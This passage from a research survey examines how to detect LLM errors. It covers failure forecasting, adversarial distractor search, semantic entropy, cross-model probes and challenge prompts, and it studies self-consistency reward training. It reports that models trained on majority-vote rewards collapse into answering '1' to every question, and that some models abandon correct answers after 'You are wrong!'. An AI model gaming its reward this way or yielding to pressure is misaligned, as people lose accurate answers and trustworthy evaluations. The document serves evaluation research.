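4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an error probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has an error probability of at least 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The straight line implies that it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, which gives a forecast that one prompt in 10,000 has an error probability of at least 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least 13%.

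Jones and colleagues tested this on harmful information and misaligned choices rather than wrong answers. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about harmful information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the test sizes they tried, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time. They assumed the test and the deployment use the same kinds of prompts, and the deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. To forecast wrong answers, an evaluator would need an answer key for the test prompts, because agreement alone doesn't give the probability of an error.

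In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the same method did worse on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast can be badly wrong when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If a model is always right on questions in miles and always wrong on questions in furlongs, a test with only miles questions produces no near-failures to extrapolate from.

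Researchers retrained models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with traps. The training set included the rare inputs, so developers using this method still need to know what kinds of input to expect.

### Searching for harmless sentences that change the answer

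An evaluator can search directly for failures instead of estimating a failure rate. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant text that would make a model get a mathematics problem wrong. Of 2,000 problems, they kept the 1,618 that DeepSeek V3, a model that doesn't reason at length, had answered correctly. GPT-4o then added text before or after each problem, with up to 20 attempts to make V3 answer wrongly.

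The search succeeded on 574 problems, or 35%. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also failed 114 of these modified problems. But when people checked those 114, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves about 55 genuine failures.

The researchers chose three additions that could go with any problem: advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer might be around 175. They tested these on 225 new problems. R1 failed 1.5% of the problems without any addition and 4.5% when an error with any of the three additions counted as a failure.

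This tripling is weaker evidence than it seems, because R1 had three chances to fail on each problem. If the additions had no effect and errors were independent, R1 would get at least one of three versions wrong 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time. Errors on the same problem probably aren't independent, so the additions may still have done some harm. The results for each addition are more useful. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the remark about cats left it unchanged. Even these figures are uncertain, because R1's error rate of 1.5% without the additions is only about three of the 225 problems.

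More recent studies planted distractors in questions instead of searching for ones that work. This measures their average effect:

- *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) increased the number of distractors in mathematics prompts from one to 50. Accuracy fell from 74.5% to 44.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 92.5% to 91.0% for Qwen3-14B, a change small enough to be noise.
- *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a red herring to a graduate economics exam. Average accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and models that reason by default were no better protected than models that can't.
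- *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla. Models that reason at length lost 14 to 20 points, while one small model without this ability lost 41.

Irrelevant information can therefore still greatly reduce accuracy, but the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps. These figures don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because nobody knows how many real questions contain similar distractors.

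### What a failure found by search shows

A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model always gets a kind of question right, but not the claim that it is right 99.9% of the time. Jones and colleagues warn that an optimised search can find cases too rare to occur in practice and can miss failures by searching in the wrong place.

The success rate of a search depends on how hard the searcher tried, so it isn't the model's failure rate. Rajeev and colleagues' search succeeded on 35% of problems with up to 20 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of producing a wrong answer, 20 attempts would succeed on about 33% of problems. Some of the wrong answers the search found might also have appeared if V3 had answered the original problem 20 times, so a fair comparison would give the unmodified problem the same number of attempts.

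A search that finds nothing can be good evidence of competence, but only if it would probably have found a failure if there were one. Kaur recommends checking this on a model known to have the weakness. Suppose a search reports a failure for 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. Finding nothing is then nine times as likely for a sound model as for a faulty one. If poor grading makes the search report a failure for 85% of sound models instead, the ratio is only 1.5. Even a search that uses hundreds of prompts counts as one trial, because each attempt depends on earlier results.

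Failures can also help evaluators decide where to look next. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the prompts' text and the results of the first five samples. They used it to rank the Qwen prompts that had not yet failed, and the tenth ranked riskiest contained 25% of the failures that appeared with 150 samples. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a model fails on one question in furlongs could measure its error rate on a random sample of furlong questions from real use. Multiplying that rate by the share of real questions that are in furlongs gives the contribution of furlong questions to the model's overall failure rate.

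## Tests that detect fragile agreement

Repeating a prompt can't show whether a model would keep its answer under other conditions, so researchers have built tests that vary more than the random sample. They reword the question, put an unrelated sentence before it, consult a second model, ask the same model to check its answer, or tell it that the answer is wrong. Each test can catch an error only if the change produces a different answer. Consulting a second model has so far been the most useful way to catch errors that the first model repeats on every sample. Asking the same model to check or defend its answer has given unreliable results.

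### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters, but free-form answers can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
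2. Have a language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, judge whether one answer implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
3. Estimate the probability p_c of each group c, either from the probabilities that the model gave to the texts or from the group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

The entropy is zero when every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. In one of the researchers' examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answered correctly with "KRAS G12C" and sometimes wrongly with "KRAS G12D". If seven samples gave the first answer and three gave the second, the entropy would be 0.61. If all ten gave the same answer, the entropy would be zero, even if that answer were wrong.

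Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Three alternatives scored about 0.69 or 0.70: entropy over the exact wording, a classifier trained on the model's internal states, and P(True), the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Semantic entropy can still group answers incorrectly. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so flagged a consistent answer as uncertain.

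Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample, and they state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. This is because, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, semantic entropy depends only on the model's own answer distribution, so swapping the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. For short answers, it also adds very little to a simple count of matching answers. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested six models in English and Chinese and found that entropy over the candidate answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for agreement.

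### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that semantic entropy can't detect. They took one greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 responses meant the same thing. Even this strict rule doesn't prove that the model would never answer differently, because an alternative answer with a probability of 18% would be absent from 15 samples about 5% of the time.

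One study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors on trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, using five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. These weren't necessarily the same errors, since a larger model may correctly answer some questions that a smaller one got wrong, while settling on a single wrong answer to others.

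To compare detectors, the researchers built two test sets for each model and dataset. Both contained the same number of right and wrong answers, but in one set every wrong answer was a self-consistent error, and in the other every wrong answer was inconsistent. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response | 0.63 | 0.82 |
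| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The score of 0.46 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing almost entirely because of how the researchers selected the errors. They kept only wrong answers on which the samples never disagreed, so these errors should have zero entropy, and a right answer can only have equal or higher entropy. With ties counted as half, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5, and a value of 0.46 would mean that about 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Two of the scores were just above 0.5, possibly because the detector used ten samples instead of the 15 that defined the errors.

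The fall in the other rows is more informative, because the way the errors were selected did not guarantee it. Response probabilities and P(True) were much worse at separating these errors from right answers than they were for inconsistent errors. Even the score for the classifier that used the model's internal states fell by 0.13.

Models make both kinds of error on a real set of questions, so the overall AUROC is the average of the two values, weighted by how common each kind is. With the Llama figures, semantic entropy would score 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.57 if three quarters were. If larger models mostly eliminate inconsistent errors, sampling-based detectors will become less useful for the errors that remain, even though the models make fewer errors overall.

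### Reading a second model's internal states

The last row of the table comes from what Tan and colleagues call a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right, using the numbers inside a language model as it processes the text. The usual probe reads the model that wrote the answer. The cross-model version also passes the question and answer through a second model and trains another probe on what happens there. The final error score is

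(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores from the first and second models, and the researchers chose the weight λ that worked best on a separate set of questions.

The second model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every comparison. When the researchers trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on the other, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, it rose by 0.01 to 0.08.

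They attribute the gain to different models making different errors, but some of it seems to come from using a better model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the original probe scored 0.825. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best value of λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the 7B model's internal states, yet it reached 0.869. The case for using a different model is stronger for small ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model alone scored 0.813, slightly worse than the 7B model, but the two together scored 0.845. A Qwen model of the same size was just as good alone, but adding it gave only 0.836. The best result, 0.879, came from Llama-3.1-70B, which was larger and from another family.

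The second model only has to read the answer once, which takes much less computation than drawing ten or more samples. But the probe needs labelled training data, and the evaluator needs access to the second model's internals. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version without labels, which measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. An evaluator can also ask several models the same question. In *Knowing Without Naming*, a predictor based on consensus across models had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for entropy within one model in the same settings.

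### How often do two models share an error?

All these methods fail when the second model makes the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This result seems to conflict with Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict.

The studies appear to conflict partly because they use different denominators. Tan and colleagues divide by all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong. If one model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model also misses 15 of them but gives the same wrong answer on only 10, the shared error rate is 10% by Tan and colleagues' method and 67% by Ding's. Tan and colleagues also use a stricter rule, which counts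 an error as shared only if the second model repeats it on every sample.

A second model's agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when that model repeats fewer of the first model's errors. Suppose 20% of a model's high-agreement answers are wrong, and a second model gives the same answer 90% of the time when the first is right. If the second model repeats 10% of the errors, an answer they agree on has a 2.7% chance of being wrong. If it repeats 40% of them, the chance is 10%. An evaluator can measure the share of repeated errors only on questions with known answers, and it will probably be higher for multiple-choice questions than for open-ended ones.

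### Changing the text around the question

*Is This Your Final Answer?* proposes a test called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, which puts a neutral sentence in front of an unchanged question. In one example, the question is how many more people visited Buckingham Palace on one day than on the day before, and the added sentence is about many tourists visiting an ancient castle at the weekend. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences, with instructions to stay on topic without supporting or contradicting the answer. To check that the sentences were neutral, the researchers compared the accuracy of 26 models on high-school statistics questions with and without them, and found no consistent change in either direction.

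The test takes 30 samples of the original question and 30 with added sentences, then measures the distance between the two answer distributions. If p_a and q_a are the shares of answer a without and with the added sentences, the formula for short answers comes to

C3 = 1 − ½ Σ_a (p_a − q_a)².

If an answer's share falls from 100% to 60% and another answer takes the remaining 40%, C3 is 1 − ½(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.84. If the two distributions are identical, C3 is 1, even when every answer is wrong.

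The table shows AUROC averaged over 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Paraphrasing" here means agreement among answers to several rewordings of the question.

| Benchmark | Agreement on one prompt | Paraphrasing | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
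| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

C3 had the highest AUROC on all six benchmarks, but the gain over ordinary agreement was between 0.015 and 0.08. Calibration improved more on some of them. On SimpleQA, the ECE fell from 0.393 for agreement to 0.166 for C3. The gain was small on the statistics questions, where C3 was only moderately better than chance. The models got a cluster of these questions wrong with or without the added sentences, and C3 gives such errors a high score.

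The formula also scores guesswork too highly. If a model gave 60 different answers in 60 samples, no answer's share would change by much, so C3 would be close to 1. This is hard to reconcile with the SimpleQA results. The models got most of those questions wrong, so an ECE of 0.166 implies a low average score, but the formula gives low scores only when a model switches from one consistent answer to another. The software may therefore differ from the published formula. The researchers also tried a simpler score, the share of matches when each original answer is paired with each answer from the changed prompts. It is low for scattered guesses, and it did about as well on SimpleQA, with an AUROC of 0.813 and an ECE of 0.155.

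The choice of added text doesn't seem to matter much. On SimpleQA, sentences from the small open model Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.833. Random snippets from the web gave 0.801, barely above the 0.792 for agreement on a single prompt.

### Why paraphrasing did worse

Surprisingly, paraphrasing did slightly worse than repeating a single prompt, even though it introduces more variation. Some of the evidence is doubtful. On SVAMP, paraphrasing's AUROC is exactly 0.020 lower for all 16 models, which would be very unlikely if the two methods had been measured separately. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, all four published metrics also worsen by nearly the same amount for almost every model. The other three benchmarks are safer to rely on. On those, paraphrasing's AUROC was lower by an average of 0.01 to 0.03, though it did better than repeating a single prompt for five of the 16 models on CommonsenseQA.

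The researchers suggest that the language model that writes the paraphrases sometimes changes a question's meaning. A model that knows the answer would then correctly give a different one and look unsure, which would hurt the ranking. Adding a sentence avoids this problem because it leaves the original question intact. Their other explanation is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer under every paraphrase. This is equally true of repeated sampling, so it can't explain why paraphrasing did worse.

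The comparison also changes both how the prompts are altered and how agreement is scored. C3 compares answers to the original prompt with answers to altered prompts, while the paraphrasing score measures only agreement among answers to the paraphrases. A fairer experiment would have people check the paraphrases and then apply the same formula to both methods. Until someone runs that experiment, the small losses are good evidence that careless rewording can cancel the benefits of rewording as a test, but only weak evidence against using it.

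*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) re-renders prompts without changing their meaning and includes a theorem on when agreement would prove that the most common answer is right. Suppose the leading wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the total probability of all wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have agreement above 1/L. If errors always split evenly between two alternatives, L is 2 and agreement above 50% is enough. If one systematic misreading produces all the errors, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which gives thresholds between 67% and 75%. But half of those questions had a lower L and needed a higher threshold, and nobody can compute L for a new question without knowing the answer.

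### Asking the model to check its own answer

In another group of tests, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*) had a model produce something that meets a condition, then asked the same model whether the output met it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In others, it writes an example of a concept or a deliberately wrong explanation, then judges what it wrote.

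They applied 12 such tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts from five benchmarks. Since some tests are easier to pass by luck, they report (C − c)/(1 − c), where C is the rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. The ten models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples of a concept. Sampling noise alone can't explain these differences, because when a test was repeated five times, an average of 92% of the runs gave the most common verdict.

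The tests reveal contradictions that repeated sampling would miss, but more consistent models were not more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency score with how often it reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they adjusted for accuracy on a medical exam, a 0.1 higher consistency score was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

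With only ten models, this is fairly weak evidence that, in general, more consistent models make more mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, in which the model gives a right answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. A general tendency to say yes could explain part of the result, because it would raise a model's score on many of the tests and make the model accept flawed medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from consistency.

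Direct self-checking has a related weakness. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of others, after allowing for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. Ding also compared agreement with P(True) on 50 GPQA questions answered by GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.19 for P(True) and 0.31 for agreement, a gap that could be due to chance with so few questions. Combining several signals gave 0.30, no better than agreement alone. Ding then dropped answers in order, least certain first, and averaged the error rate among the remaining answers over all cut-offs. This average was 0.37 for the combination and 0.44 for agreement, so the combination may be somewhat more useful, though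 50 questions are too few to be sure.

### Challenging the answer

People often test an answer by asking "Are you sure?" Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tried this in *Certainty robustness* with 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" and checked the model's new answer against the key.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right to wrong | Wrong to right | "You are wrong!": right to wrong | Wrong to right |
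|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

If a challenge only drew a second sample, right-to-wrong changes would be about as common as wrong-to-right changes, whatever the model's accuracy. Several pairs in the table fit this pattern, such as Claude's 9 and 10 after "Are you sure?" Resampling doesn't explain the 72 right answers that GPT-5.2 abandoned after the same question, or the 93 that Claude abandoned after "You are wrong!" In those cases, the challenge itself made the models give up correct answers. So a change of answer under pressure is poor evidence that the first answer was fragile in any other way.

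For Gemini 3 Pro, a change after "Are you sure?" was a useful warning, since at least seven of every nine changed answers had been wrong at first. For GPT-5.2, the study doesn't show whether a change suggested that the first answer was right or wrong, because Saadat and Nemzer didn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. The share of GPT-5.2's changed answers that were wrong at first could be anywhere from 8%, if there were no such changes, to 48%, if every wrong answer changed. An evaluator using this test would have to measure these rates for each model and each wording of the follow-up question.

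In a separate test, Saadat and Nemzer asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. They added that number to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 169 right answers and 13,795 points, which they interpret as good calibration. But it would have scored 13,800 with the same answers if it had stated 100 every time, so the score mainly reflects accuracy.

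### Checking one answer

Suppose a model answers 40 in all 20 samples of the problem about Henry's 60-mile bike trip, because it ignores the second stop. The evaluator doesn't know that the right answer is 25. The results below are invented to show how each test could turn out and what it would require.

| Test | Result | Model responses | Errors it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | 40 every time, so entropy is 0 | 20 | Any error that the model repeats |
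| Reword the question | 40 on seven wordings and 25 on three | 50, for ten wordings with five samples each | Errors that don't depend on wording |
| Add neutral sentences | 40 in 27 of 30 samples and 25 in three, so C3 is 0.99 | 60, half without the sentences | Errors that don't depend on context |
| Ask a second model | 25 every time | 5 | Errors that both models make |
| Ask the same model to check | It accepts 40 | 1 | Errors that the model also makes as a judge |
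| Ask "Are you sure?" | It changes to 25 | 1 | Errors that the model defends |

The first test gives no warning. The third gives almost none, because the formula squares the differences, so a 10-point shift barely changes the score. An evaluator should look at the new answers as well as the score. Rewording shows that something is wrong, but a majority vote over the ten wordings would still return 40. Someone also has to write the wordings and check that they all mean the same thing, which may cost more than generating the 50 responses.

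Checking the answer against a second model gives the clearest signal for the resources it uses. The disagreement shows that at least one of the models is wrong, but it doesn't prove that 25 is right. The change after "Are you sure?" also suggests an error, but it would be weak evidence if the model often abandoned right answers.

For a more specific check that would settle this case, the evaluator can take 40 as given and ask how long the whole trip would be. The three parts would total 20 + 40 + 15 = 75 miles, which contradicts the 60 in the question, while 25 gives 60. This takes a single response, or none if the evaluator does the addition. It works because the problem contains enough information to test an answer. A question about a historical date or a drug's target doesn't, so if every model has learned the same misconception, the evaluator would have to check a reliable source to find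 the error.

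## Training a model to agree with itself

The tests so far measure agreement in a finished model, but developers can also train a model to agree with itself by rewarding it whenever its answer matches the majority of its own samples. This training has greatly improved accuracy in mathematics without using an answer key. But a wrong answer that the model always repeats earns the same reward as a right one, and in some experiments the model ended up giving one answer to every question. High agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of skill after such training.

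### How a vote becomes a label

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, a program scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics, the program usually compares each answer with the correct one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a vote instead:

1. Draw 16 questions and take 32 samples of each.
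2. Treat the most common answer to each question as if it were correct.
3. Give a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Make responses with above-average rewards for their question more likely, and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with new questions, using the updated model for the next votes.

Suppose ten sampled responses to the problem about Henry's bike trip give 25 six times, 40 three times and 45 once. Responses that end in 25 get more than the average reward of 0.6, so the update favours them. If 40 had appeared six times and 25 three times, the update would favour 40 just as strongly. Once all ten responses agree, they all get the same reward, so the question no longer changes the model, even if the answer is wrong.

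*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If training did nothing else, one sample would become as accurate as a vote over many samples was before training, but the vote would not improve.

### Gains without an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. The table gives single-sample accuracy before and after this training.

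| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains in mathematics are large, but some of them probably come from learning to finish answers within the token limit. Before training, a smaller model from the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of the medium ones. A lack of mathematical skill can't easily explain why it did worse on the easier problems. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71%.

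The models also improved by more than the single-question theory allows. After training, one sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate on average than a vote of 64 samples had been before. Training on some questions must therefore have helped with others.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to what they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0. But the 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they were. When the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and every right answer gets 0. Lucky hits limit the damage from a bad label, but they can't explain how the model learns to solve that question.

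Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines many questions, and at the batch sizes they studied, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question's own contribution. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while the right labels push in a shared direction. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed, but they calculate that the update still made a right answer more likely on 82% of those.

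This works only if the errors have little in common. When the researchers reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the average update kept its direction. When they instead used a rule based on response length to choose which 20% to reverse, the update's cosine with the correct direction fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Voting should therefore be a poor substitute for an answer key when a model has the same misconception about many questions.

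Training with the correct answers still did better than vote-based training. On MATH-500, vote-based training raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 percentage points but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6. With correct answers, the gains were 26.2 and 9.9 points. So vote-based training mostly raised single-sample accuracy to what the model could already achieve by voting.

### One answer to every question

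Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems. On separate test problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training that used correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

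The reward allows this because its average on a question is the model's agreement with itself, which doesn't depend on the correct answer. A model that always answers 1 has perfect agreement, so it earns the same full reward as a model that solves every problem, even though it is right only on the questions whose answer is 1.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that during vote-based training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the average reward rose by nearly half while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered 1 to nearly every question, which was correct for about 2.4% of them.

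The single-question theory predicts that a model will settle on a separate fixed answer for each question, not one answer for all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set determines which happens. When the model trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer per problem, the rewards stopped changing, and accuracy stayed high. With thousands of new problems, a habit that earns the reward on any question, even an unseen one, may be easier to learn than mathematics.

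### When vote-based training works

Studies from 2026 suggest that success depends largely on what the model could do beforehand. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 questions with majority-vote rewards. Only the models specialised in mathematics made lasting gains. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 updates. A small Llama model that had failed could learn from votes after the researchers trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. It did best when they had also trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training it on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning didn't help.

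In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with every reward they derived from a model's own outputs, including rewards for confidence. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model than on the training settings. The collapse did not occur with small training sets, even when every initial vote was wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse or at least delay it:

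- **Stop early.** Correct answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- **Fix the labels.** If the votes all come from the original model, answering 1 to everything no longer earns the full reward. Accuracy was about as good as with updated votes, though any wrong labels remain.
- **Use easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of the problems showed no collapse in three passes through the data. Choosing the problems with the highest initial agreement worked, so this needs no answer key.

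Other methods adjust training according to the strength of the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) withholds the positive reward when no answer has a clear lead. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the updates more cautious when the vote is split. Both reduce errors from close votes, but neither prevents the model from training on a wrong answer with high agreement.

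### Rewarding agreement across wordings

Agreement across paraphrases looks like a better target because it at least covers more than one prompt. *RoParQ* trained three small models on multiple-choice questions paired with paraphrases. It instructed each model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that it would choose the same option. The table shows results on held-out questions. "Spread" is the average standard deviation of accuracy across a question's three wordings, converted from the study's logarithmic score. A lower spread means greater consistency.

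| Model | Accuracy, general knowledge | Spread | Accuracy, mathematics | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 points | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 points | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 points | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 points |

Consistency and accuracy each improved in five of the six comparisons, but not the same five. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but got more answers wrong, and Mistral became less consistent but got more right. An evaluator who saw only the spread would have misjudged the change in accuracy both times.

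Llama's large gains in consistency may also partly reflect how the study chose its questions. It kept those that Llama had answered inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would probably have made it seem more consistent on them. The other two models weren't used to select the questions, and their spread changed by at most 2 points. The same two AI models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing, so the results don't show how well the gains carry over to the way people write.

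Voting can use paraphrases too. In a method that He and colleagues describe, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that votes across both versions stayed accurate in three Qwen models, while ordinary vote-based training collapsed. Paraphrases may make it harder for a model to learn the habit of answering 1, but a model that answered 1 to both versions would still earn both points.

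### The case for optimizing consistency

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train models for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each response separately, so it can miss faults that are visible only when responses are compared. For example, if a model agrees with whatever opinion a user states, each reply can look reasonable by itself. The paper also argues that judging whether two answers are consistent is often easier than writing a correct one.

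They mean much more by consistency than repeated answers to one prompt:

- **Invariance:** The answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the wording or the user's opinion.
- **Equivariance:** The answer changes as it should when the question changes. A model that learns a new fact should also reject statements that contradict it.
- **Self-description:** What a model reports about itself matches what it does. Calibrated confidence is one example.
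- **Self-alignment:** The model's behaviour moves towards its own descriptions or judgments of good behaviour.

Equivariance rules out the constant answer. If Henry's trip grows from 60 to 80 miles, the distance between the stops must grow by 20, so a model that answers 1 both times fails. But a model that ignores the second stop answers 40 and then 60, which also differ by 20. It could also pass a reversed version by ignoring the same stop when it calculates the trip's length. Checks on how answers relate can catch careless or contradictory answers, but not a misreading that the model applies everywhere.

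Pres and colleagues accept that useless behaviour can satisfy a consistency measure, so they don't recommend training on consistency alone. One of their proposals is to maximise

L + λC,

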